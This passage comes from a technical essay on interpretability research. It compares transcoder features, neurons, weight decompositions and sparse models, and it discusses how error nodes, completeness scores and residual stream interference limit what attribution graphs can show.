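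The two methods also produced conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for "sell" and related words. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 prompts without them, so they weren't specific to the licence. Reversing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The cross-layer graph contained no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model simply looks up the memorised text.

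The researchers say they can't be certain which graph is right, since nobody knows how Gemma does this. But I would be surprised if the verb-list step were purely an artifact of the per-layer transcoder, because changing that step altered the model's grammar on text the model had never seen.

Ameisen and colleagues had found a similar case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the repeated Copenhagen features in their per-layer graph activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph merges the repeated Copenhagen features and shows none of this interaction. Merging seven copies of one feature loses little, but omitting the interaction matters more, because Denmark is a different concept from Copenhagen and is the answer to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the cross-layer transcoder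 is unfaithful here to the extent that the model really works as the per-layer graph shows.

Cross-layer transcoders tend to leave out intermediate steps, so when one does include a step, such as Texas between Dallas and Austin in the earlier example, that step is less likely to be a product of the transcoder's training.

### Is it enough to be right about unusual inputs?

When the Boolean network first appeared online, a commenter suggested testing the transcoder on inputs other than 1 and −1. For example, if *a* is 0.2, *c* is 1, and *b* and *d* are −1, then *e* is 0.2, *g* is 1, and the network outputs 0.2. A transcoder that has learned a table of 16 cases need not give the same answer. The commenter thought unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about such inputs.

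The researchers agreed that a faithful replacement should do well on unfamiliar inputs, but thought it must also compute in the same way as the original layer. Two programs can give the same product for every pair of numbers and still work differently, if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.

The commenter's standard is enough for many practical purposes, but not for the comparison with symbols, which concerns what the operations apply to. The difference between the two multiplication programs can also be tested, because they would respond differently if someone changed a running total halfway through.

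### Neurons as an alternative

A good test of transcoder features is whether simpler units explain the same computation. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with the model's own neurons, ignoring weakly active neurons, and the transcoders did much better on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski got a similar result at first. On Gemma 3 4B, using only the most active neurons predicted the layers' outputs worse than always guessing the average. But with the trained linear correction described earlier, neurons did better than the transcoders in the replacement model as a whole. This pattern held across the models they tested.

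They also examined 13 open transcoders to see how many features were near-copies of neurons. A feature counts as a near-copy if its encoder and decoder directions both have cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron. The table shows some of their results for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Near-copies among all features | Near-copies among feature activations |
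|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |

The remaining features did badly on tests of faithfulness. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. The near-copies alone also scored about 0.3, while all the remaining features together scored about 0.05. Olah's point about superposition may explain why even a good transcoder scores well below 1, but it doesn't explain why the remaining features contribute so little.

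Many of these features also depend on the transcoder's random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those values. Two transcoders with a million features each shared only about 22,000, and nearly half of those were near-copies of neurons. If retraining a transcoder gives a different set of symbols, most of them probably aren't symbols the model itself uses.

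Evidence from arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing these features' contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other transcoder features also seemed to be involved in addition but had no strong effect.

Transcoders sometimes appear to separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons become active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this evidence as preliminary.

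*Sparse Transformer* tested a transcoder on a model whose known units were single neurons by design. The transcoder roughly recovered those units, but the test can't settle the question because it doesn't show whether a transcoder can find units spread over many neurons.

### Operations instead of features

Transcoders may also divide the computation too finely. In Anthropic's models, transcoders represent addition with separate features for cases such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this description "accurate in some sense" but says it misses important structure. Other research suggests that language models store numbers in a geometric arrangement that makes addition simple.

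For example, a model could place the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding 6 would then mean turning by 216 degrees, whatever the starting digit. Starting from 9, at 324 degrees, the turn would end at 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of 5. Ten rotations would cover every pair of digits, while a lookup table would need 100 entries.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues therefore replaced MLP layers with a mixture of linear transforms:

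$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_t \phi\left(\mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{x} - b_t\right)\,U_tV_t\,\mathbf{x}$$

The first factor determines whether transform *t* is active, much as an encoder does for a feature. An active feature always writes the same direction, but an active transform multiplies the whole input vector by the matrix *U*<sub>t</sub>*V*<sub>t</sub>, so the direction it writes depends on the input.

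In the 18-layer model, the transforms matched the Jacobians of the real layers substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units did. The transcoders' match got worse as they grew, while the transforms' match was more stable. Part of the transforms' advantage comes from counting each one as a single unit. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while a single transform can respond in hundreds.

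This design is in one way closer to a symbol system, because it separates operations from what they act on. The transforms are the operations, and they act on separate features found by an autoencoder. A transcoder feature, by contrast, both represents something and carries out a step. In the results so far, the separation is less clear. In one graph, a "France" feature excited a "Paris" feature through a transform specific to France, although a general operation would work for any country.

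### Decomposing the weights

Lucius Bushnaq has proposed a stricter standard for any decomposition, which is that removing one of its parts should have the same effect as some change to the model's weights. For example, a layer that multiplies both numbers in a pair by 5 turns (1, 0) into (5, 0), (0, 1) into (0, 5) and (0.6, 0.8) into (3, 4). A transcoder trained only on these three inputs could have a separate feature for each. Removing the third feature would then change the third output but not the other two. No change to the layer's weights could do this, because any matrix that gives the first two outputs must also give the third. The three features are therefore not separate parts of the layer.

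Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid the problem by decomposing the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, **v**<sub>c</sub>, and writes another, **u**<sub>c</sub>. For each token, a second network predicts which pieces are needed. Training requires the model to give nearly the same output when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Testing only with all of them removed would miss pieces that cancel each other out and can be removed only as a pair. The requirement also excludes a decomposition that memorises a separate piece for each training example, because leaving those pieces in place would disrupt the others.

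*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the approach, used only toy models with known mechanisms. The new method decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs about 205 per token. When the researchers varied the number of pieces allowed from half to four times the original number, the number in use hardly changed, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is an advantage of the new method, because the number of pieces in use seems to depend on the model and not on the researchers' settings.

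But the method doesn't yet meet its own standard. Running the model with only the pieces judged necessary raised its prediction error to the level it had reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces found some that did moderate damage, and a longer search found some that changed the model's output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that their graphs show which pieces influence which, but not how the pieces combine inside the neurons. Transcoders do give a complete account of that step, though it may be wrong.

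### Training a model to have readable parts

Researchers can avoid choosing between decompositions by training a model that doesn't need to be decomposed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections.

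One of these models has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. The mechanism has nine connections. Fixing everything outside such circuits at its average value did not impair the models' performance on their tasks, but fixing only the circuits in this way ruined it.

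Another circuit counts brackets by averaging over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, because the extra text would dilute the average. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Since nobody had seen this failure before, predicting it is much better evidence for the mechanism than explaining a success would be.

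These circuits come close to meeting the requirements of the comparison with symbols, since the readable units are part of the model itself and demonstrably affect its next step. They show that a transformer can compute this way, but not that ordinary ones do. The sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual weights in such models have a clear role, which isn't true of ordinary models.

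### What follows when the decompositions disagree

A rule needs definite symbols to apply to. In an ordinary transformer, transcoder features, neurons, transforms and pieces of the weights each account for part of the same computation, and no method is best on every test, so it is hard to argue that the model's operations apply to transcoder features in particular.

A defender can reply that several descriptions of a system may be correct at once. We can correctly describe a running program by its source code, its machine instructions or the voltages in the chip. A table entry for 6 + 9 and a rotation by 216 degrees might likewise describe the same addition at different levels of detail.

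The comparison with compiled code holds only if the two descriptions are compatible. A compiler specifies exactly how each line of source code becomes machine instructions, but nobody has such a translation between most transcoder features and the neurons beneath them. The table and the rotation also lead to different predictions. If the model used a table, removing the entry for 6 + 9 could leave 7 + 9 intact, whereas if it used rotations, any change to the step that adds 9 should affect both sums.

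The reply is most convincing for features that closely match neurons. Transcoders trained from different random starts learn many of the same ones, and these features account for most of the transcoder's agreement with the real layer. But early layers have few such features, so the case for transcoder features is much weaker there.

The reply can't reconcile the two graphs of the MIT licence. In one, the answer passes through a general step for lists of verbs, and in the other it doesn't. The graphs therefore give different causes for the answer, and describing either one in more detail wouldn't remove that difference.

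## What do the error nodes show about computation outside the features?

An error node stands for the part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder missed on one prompt. At layer ℓ and one token position, this is

$$\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$$

where **y**<sup>ℓ</sup> is what the layer really added to the residual stream on this prompt and **ŷ**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the transcoder's prediction. This missed part is in the stream along with everything else, so it can excite or inhibit later features just as a feature's output can.

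However, nothing in the graph leads to an error node. The real layer computed the missed part from its input using neurons that the graph doesn't contain, so error nodes "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it.

In an earlier example, the error was (0.5, −0.2). Suppose a later feature has encoder direction (1, 1) and reads the error directly from the residual stream. The edge from the error to that feature is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For a feature with encoder direction (0.4, 1), the edge from the same error is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The effect of an error therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

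A contribution of 0.3 from error nodes can determine whether a feature is active. The target feature had a threshold of 1.05, and its input was 1.3 with the errors but would have been 1.0 without them. Without the errors, the feature would have been inactive and written nothing. We can trace the 1.0 back towards the prompt, but we can trace the 0.3 only as far as the layer where the error arose.

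### Completeness and replacement scores

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than errors. Both use the rescaled, unsigned edges from pruning and the influence matrix *B*, which adds up the strengths of all paths between two nodes. Every path to the output can be traced to a token or an error node, since only those have no incoming edges.

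The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node, it takes the share of direct input that doesn't come from errors, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e} \qquad\qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

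Here *t* is the output, *e* runs over the tokens, *v* runs over the features and the output, and *f*<sub>v</sub> is the share of node *v*'s input that comes from tokens and features. The output has a weight of 1.

Suppose three nodes lead to an output: one token, one error node and one feature. Their rescaled edges are:

| From | To the feature | To the output |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.8 | 0.1 |
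| Error node | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Feature | – | 0.6 |

The token's influence on the output is 0.1 directly plus 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 through the feature, or 0.58 in total. The error node's influence is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the replacement score is 0.58. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes. That share is 0.8 for the feature, which has a weight of 0.6, and 0.7 for the output, which has a weight of 1. The completeness score is therefore (0.6 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7) / 1.6, or about 0.74.

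The gap between the two scores grows as chains get longer. Suppose a token leads to the output through a chain of four features, and the output and each feature get 10% of their input from errors. The completeness score is 0.90, as it would be for a chain of any length. The replacement score is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59, because new errors enter at each of the five steps.

### How large the errors are

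The completeness and replacement scores measure how much influence the errors have, which the reconstruction errors of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku don't show. Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for a graph of one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The averages over their 260 test prompts appear only in a chart, which shows that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores most and that adding features helped less and less.

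Two papers from 2026 give numbers for typical scores. Draye and colleagues report approximate values for their transcoders on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. Their best version activates exactly 360 features per token across all layers, with no fixed number for each layer.

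| Study | Model | Unexplained MLP output | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | 11.5% | 0.61 (one graph) | 0.80 (one graph) |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% | – | – |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The rows are not a ranking of the methods, because the models and prompts differ. The last row does show how errors build up. Important nodes in the Qwen graphs got about 90% of their input from tokens and features on average, yet 38% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes.

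The size of the errors also varies by layer. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Ameisen's group found that abstract features are common in the middle layers of their models. If Qwen is similar, the errors are largest in the layers where we would expect intermediate steps, such as Texas between Dallas and Austin.

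The diagrams that people read explain less than these scores suggest, because pruning removes more of the influence. If we count pruned nodes as errors, the completeness of one acronym graph was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the default 55. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the cause of the refusal because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

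### Why a high score isn't enough

The scores measure shares of influence inside the local replacement model, not what the original model would do without the errors. They also can't detect a transcoder that gets the right output by the wrong mechanism. Olah's transcoder with a feature for the memorised list would have no error on that list, so all the influence would run through its features and both scores would be perfect. A perfect replacement score doesn't make a graph's units the right ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph made from all of a model's neurons scores 1.0, since nothing is left over.

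The advantage of transcoders over neurons is that they score well with few active units, and even that advantage isn't consistent. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison on 30 prompts, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the same number of neurons when about 10 to 100 units were active, but another type of transcoder did not outscore the neurons.

A transcoder with larger errors can also get a higher replacement score. One transcoder that Zhuo's group tested left 32.2% of the MLP output unexplained and had a replacement score of 0.589. Another left 27.6% unexplained but scored 0.577. The first had 452 active features per token and the second had 360, so the first offered more paths through features.

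The scores also don't reliably show whether the errors matter. They ignore signs, so two errors that contribute 0.3 and −0.3 to a feature count as 0.6 of influence, even though they cancel out. The scores can also understate the errors' importance. In the example with the threshold of 1.05, the contributions without their signs were 1.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so tokens and features supplied 1.4 of 1.7, or 82%. The target feature looks mostly explained, but it would not have activated without the errors.

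Researchers have to study the errors directly to find out what they do. The errors might contain features that are missing because the dictionary, the transcoder's full set of features, is too small. They might also be noise that later layers ignore, or contain computation that sparse features don't carry at all. Each explanation could be true of a different part of the error.

Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't apply directly to transcoders. An autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations, and its error is the part missing from the reconstruction. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its error can also include mistakes about what the layer does with that input.

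### Features missing from the dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues think their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model knows. When a needed feature is missing, the graph shows its effect as an error and omits the earlier steps that produced it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to look for features that an autoencoder is missing. If its errors consist of missing features, a linear formula should be able to predict them from the model's state. Suppose the state is (3, 1, 2), where each number is the strength of one feature. An autoencoder that lacks the third feature reconstructs (3, 1, 0), so its error is (0, 0, 2). If another input produces the state (1, 0, 5), the error is (0, 0, 5). A single matrix that keeps the third number and sets the others to zero predicts the error every time.

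They fitted such formulas for autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using 150,000 activations, and tested them on another 97,000. The formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, and about half in typical cases. The predictable part shrank as the autoencoders got larger, as expected if the added features captured what had been missing. Larger autoencoders still did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

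More specialised training also seems to help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on a single domain capture linear structure that broadly trained ones leave in their errors, though a smaller, nonlinear error remains. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) found signs that autoencoders trained on web text miss structure in computer code. The clearest cases involved whitespace, which matters much more in code than in ordinary prose.

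The same paper shows mathematically that training a dictionary can leave out a real feature. Adjusting an existing feature to capture the missing one may not lower the training loss if the missing one varies widely while the existing one is inactive. A feature's absence from a well-trained dictionary therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

The best evidence on transcoders is that their errors fall slowly as dictionaries grow. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cut the unexplained share by about 11%. At that rate, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. They tested only a fourfold range of sizes, too narrow to tell whether the error would keep falling or level off.

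### Noise that later layers ignore

In early 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that autoencoder errors change a model's predictions much more than random changes of the same size do. This suggested that the errors contained something important. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the comparison was unfair because Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas a model's real states vary far more in some directions than in others.

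They instead took the difference between two random vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as real states. Changes in these directions affected GPT-2's predictions about as much as the autoencoder's errors did, although the result varied between layers. The errors no longer looked unusual, but they still affected the predictions.

Stronger evidence for harmless errors comes from autoencoders that Dan Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's final predictions rather than its internal state. These reconstruct the state poorly but barely change the output. Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's state further and further in the direction of such an autoencoder's error. The predictions stayed almost the same up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. The average distance between two real states was about 82, so even a large change can be harmless in some directions.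 However, an autoencoder trained this way might preserve the prediction by sending the computation along a different path.

*ReSAE* (2026) also found that large reconstruction errors needn't change a model's predictions much. It trains each autoencoder only on the part of a layer's state that a linear formula doesn't predict. When reconstructions replaced the states of several layers at once, these autoencoders reconstructed the states less accurately than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better.

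*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that give better predictions than the model's original states. The researchers split the error into a part that lies within the directions relevant to prediction and a part perpendicular to them, then added each part back separately. They concluded that leaving out the perpendicular part improved the predictions. That part is noise in the sense that the model does better without it. But if removing it helps, later layers must have been responding to it, whereas the second test for symbols requires later steps to ignore whatever isn't in the features.

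Engels and colleagues also found that the errors affect the model's predictions. They replaced a state in Gemma 2 9B with its reconstruction, then added back either the linearly predictable part of the error or the rest. Each part repaired the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. If either part had been harmless noise, adding it back should have made little difference.

### Computation that sparse features don't carry

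The nonlinear part of the error, which no linear formula could predict, behaved differently from the rest. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, it stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features didn't change. In other layers it shrank somewhat. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained and had features that were slightly harder to interpret, while the one trained on the linear part left 54% unexplained.

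A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The error must therefore have some other cause too, besides the encoder picking the wrong features. Some of the nonlinear error may still come from the autoencoder rather than the model. Engels and colleagues could predict half of it from the autoencoder's output, though they warn that this is partly true by definition, because they calculate the error from that output.

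Curved structures may cause errors that are hard to remove by adding features. Suppose a model stores a quantity as a position on a circle, and only one feature can be active at a time. With 10 features spaced evenly around the circle, a position can be up to 18 degrees from the nearest one, so the reconstruction error can reach sin 18° = 0.31 times the circle's radius. The maximum error falls to 0.16 times the radius with 20 features and 0.08 with 40. Each feature covers a small arc, but the model might compute with the angle as a whole, as in the earlier example of adding digits by rotation.

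*The Geometric Wall* (2026) estimated how much error would remain in each layer of two Gemma 2 models if the dictionary kept growing while the number of active features stayed fixed. It links this error to the curved shapes formed by the model's states. The estimates use published autoencoders whose training varied with their size, and most layers had only two sizes to compare. Some of the remaining error may therefore reflect how the autoencoders were trained.

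*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines a related risk, that a growing dictionary might use its new features to divide common curves more finely and never learn the rarer features. The researchers couldn't tell whether this happens in practice. In toy examples where the distance from the centre varied as well as the angle, the autoencoders soon stopped dividing the curve, so real curves may be less of a problem than perfect circles.

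A persistent error in reconstructing a circle wouldn't by itself show that the model computes without features. Four features pointing up, down, left and right can represent every position on the circle exactly if two may be active at once. Training doesn't reach this solution when the penalty for active features is high. To learn whether the model computes with features, we would have to test whether the next layer responds to those four directions, to small arcs or to the angle.

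### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Swapping errors between prompts would help to settle the matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when the prompt mentions Dallas and "Sacramento" when it mentions Oakland. Researchers could run the original model on the Dallas prompt, subtract the recorded errors at some layers and add the errors from the Oakland prompt, leaving the contributions of the Dallas prompt's features at those layers in place.

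| If the errors are mainly | After the swap, the answer | With a much better transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Shifts towards Sacramento | New features have this effect instead |
| Ignored noise | Stays the same | Makes no difference to the answer |
| Computation outside sparse features | Shifts towards Sacramento | The errors keep this effect |

Errors from an unrelated prompt, scaled to the same size, would serve as a control. If they disturbed the answer just as much, the swap would only show that the model is sensitive to unfamiliar states. Deleting the errors is less informative because the model never normally runs without them, so deletion also puts it in an unfamiliar state.

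The two explanations that predict a shift would be hard to tell apart even then. If the effect stayed in the errors after researchers trained a better transcoder, someone could always argue that an even better one would capture it. To show convincingly that computation happens outside sparse features, researchers would need to identify what carries it. If a circular representation carries it, for example, they could rotate the state by a chosen angle and check whether the answer changes by the corresponding amount.

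### Do thresholds restore the signal?

A digital computer can be a symbol system despite physical noise because its components correct small errors before they accumulate. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 1 volt stands for 1, a component that receives 0.9 volts treats it as a 1 and sends out almost exactly 1 volt, so the deviation doesn't reach the next component. Without this correction, 50 components that each added 0.02 volts of error could turn a 0 into a 1.

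Feature thresholds do something similar only when a feature is inactive. The table shows how an error of 0.3 affects a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.05.

| Input without the error | Input with the error | Activation without the error | Activation with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

In the first row, the threshold removes the error completely. In the second, it turns a small error into a large change. The same can happen in a digital circuit near its threshold, so engineers design circuits to keep signals well away from it. In the last row, the error passes through in full, whereas a circuit that restored its signals would give the same output for 2.0 and 2.3. Most of these thresholds are also part of the transcoder, not the original model.

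The original model itself tolerates some error. When Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's state a short way in the direction of an ordinary autoencoder's error, its predictions hardly changed at first, then changed roughly in proportion to the distance.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) instead moved one state step by step towards another and recorded where the model's response rose fastest. On average, this happened at step 41.1 when the target was a real state, step 41.5 when it was an autoencoder's reconstruction of a real state, and step 52.5 when it was a random state. The model reacted to the reconstruction almost as it did to the real state, so the part missing from the reconstruction can't contain much of what triggers this rise.

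However, the deviation may stay in the residual stream, which carries it past later layers, even when it has no visible effect on the next word. A flat response at the output therefore doesn't show that a transformer corrects its signal at every step, as a digital circuit does.

Running the replacement model amounts to deleting every error, so it allows a more direct comparison with a digital computer. Resetting every voltage in a working computer to exactly 0 or 1 volt would not change its answers. Deleting the errors in the 18-layer model changed its most likely next word on half of the test prompts. Even allowing for the exclusion of easy prompts, this is evidence against the view that the next step depends almost entirely on the features. At most, that might be true of the features of a much better transcoder.

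### Can an incomplete description be true?

Defenders of attribution graphs can reply that a description can be correct without being complete. A map of a city's underground lines can show the stations in the right order while leaving out the streets. Ameisen and colleagues describe their circuits as only part of the model's computation, and say they found interesting mechanisms despite the errors.

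The reply works well for the Dallas example. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku left more than a fifth of the MLP output unexplained, yet replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The features therefore had the effect shown in the graph, whatever the errors contained.

But the errors were still present during that experiment, because changing a feature's contribution leaves the rest of the real MLP output in place. The swap therefore shows only that the later steps respond to the Texas features when the errors are present. The features might not have been enough without the errors, and different errors might have led to a different answer.

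## How do the residual stream and attention carry effects between features?

When an attribution graph shows one feature exciting another, the effect passes through parts of the model that the features don't replace. Within one token position it travels along the residual stream, and between positions it also passes through an attention layer. Some transcoders add another route, a linear path around their own features. These routes aren't features, but a computer also moves its symbols over wires that aren't symbols. A route therefore counts against the comparison with symbols only if it selects or changes what it carries in a way that the features don't determine.

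### Interference in the residual stream

The residual stream does nothing except add. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, write its state at one token position as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} + \mathbf{p}$$

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is a feature's activation, **d**<sub>i</sub> is the direction it writes, **ε** is everything the features miss and **p** is a vector that marks the token's position in the text. A later feature reads this sum by taking its dot product with the feature's encoder direction. It therefore receives something from every active feature whose direction isn't exactly perpendicular to that encoder, whether or not the two have anything to do with each other.

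Suppose the stream has only two numbers. A feature for Polish surnames writes (1, 0), and an unrelated feature for semicolons writes (0.2, 0.98). A later feature about Poland has the encoder direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5.

| Active features | Input to the Poland feature | Its activation |
|---|---|---|
| Surname at 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Semicolon at 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Surname at 1, semicolon at 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
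| Semicolon at 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

As with transcoder errors, the threshold removes the interference only while the feature stays inactive. In the last row, the semicolon activates the Poland feature without any surname. By contrast, the tape machine's symbolic rule, which writes P whenever it finds "P and Q", does nothing when it finds "P or Q", however many copies of "P or Q" are on the tape.

In a real model the stream has far more numbers, so each unrelated feature contributes much less, but there are also many more of them. In a stream of 1,000 numbers, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.03. If 88 unrelated features were active at strength 1, their contributions would partly cancel and typically total about 0.3, compared with 1 from a single perfectly matched feature.

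Real feature directions aren't random, and training can keep features apart if they often occur together. Ameisen and colleagues point out that interference between features that are never active together has no effect on ordinary text. So the figure of 0.3 may be too high. Neighbouring wires in a computer also disturb each other slightly, and engineers only have to keep the disturbance small. Interference makes the features less precise than symbols, but it doesn't show that the stream computes anything.

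Normalisation is a more awkward case because it divides the whole stream by its overall size, so one feature can change another's input even when the two write in perpendicular directions. Suppose the vector is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. A feature that reads the first number receives 3/5 = 0.6. If another feature adds 12 to the third number, the length becomes 13 and the first feature receives only 3/13, or about 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, it would turn off. The graph can't show this effect because it holds the divisor fixed. However, normalisation scales everything in the stream by the same factor, so it acts more like a volume control than an operation on particular content.

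### A linear path around the features

The skip transcoder of Paulo and colleagues has a route that does transform its content. It adds a second matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1\right) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

The first term is an ordinary transcoder. TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the others to zero. The term *W*<sub>skip</sub>**x** is the entire input multiplied by a learned matrix, and it contributes whether or not any feature is active.

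Paulo and colleagues added the linear path because a few active features can respond to changes in only a few directions, whereas a real MLP layer responds in many. They suggest that with the extra matrix, the features don't have to imitate the linear part of the layer. In Pythia-160M with 64 active features, replacing an MLP layer with a plain transcoder raised the prediction error by 1.46%, and adding the linear path cut this to 0.59%. The plain transcoder unexpectedly did better with 32 active features than with 64, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the linear path helped in both settings, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted the design because of this improvement.

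The linear path did not seem to make the features less interpretable. They scored 81.1% with it and 77.5% without it, in the same test of feature descriptions on which transcoders outscored autoencoders. But these scores cover only the features, and some of the computation had moved into the linear path's matrix. For one layer of Pythia-160M, that matrix contains about 590,000 numbers, and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work.

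Multiplying by this matrix is not an operation over features because, like the linear step in Smolensky's scheme, it has no threshold that would favour one way of dividing the input over another. If the matrix rotates every vector by 90 degrees, for example, we could equally describe it as turning a feature in the direction (1, 0) into one in the direction (0, 1), or a feature in the direction (1, 1) into one in the direction (−1, 1). The matrix also acts on the parts of the input that no feature represents.

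Paulo and colleagues expect that researchers could still trace circuits through the linear path. They are probably right, since an edge can pass through a fixed matrix just as it passes through an attention layer. But the edge would include some of the MLP layer's computation, which would appear in the graph as an effect merely carried from one feature to another.

The result suggests that part of an MLP layer's behaviour is close to linear, and that sparse features are an inefficient way to describe that part. It is harder to say how much the result tells us about the original model, which has no separate linear path in its MLP layers. The drop in error also doesn't measure the matrix's contribution, because the features change when researchers train them alongside it.

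### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs show what each attention head moves, but they hold its attention pattern fixed at the one recorded on the prompt. Studies still do this in 2026, including Hanna and Ameisen's work on planning.

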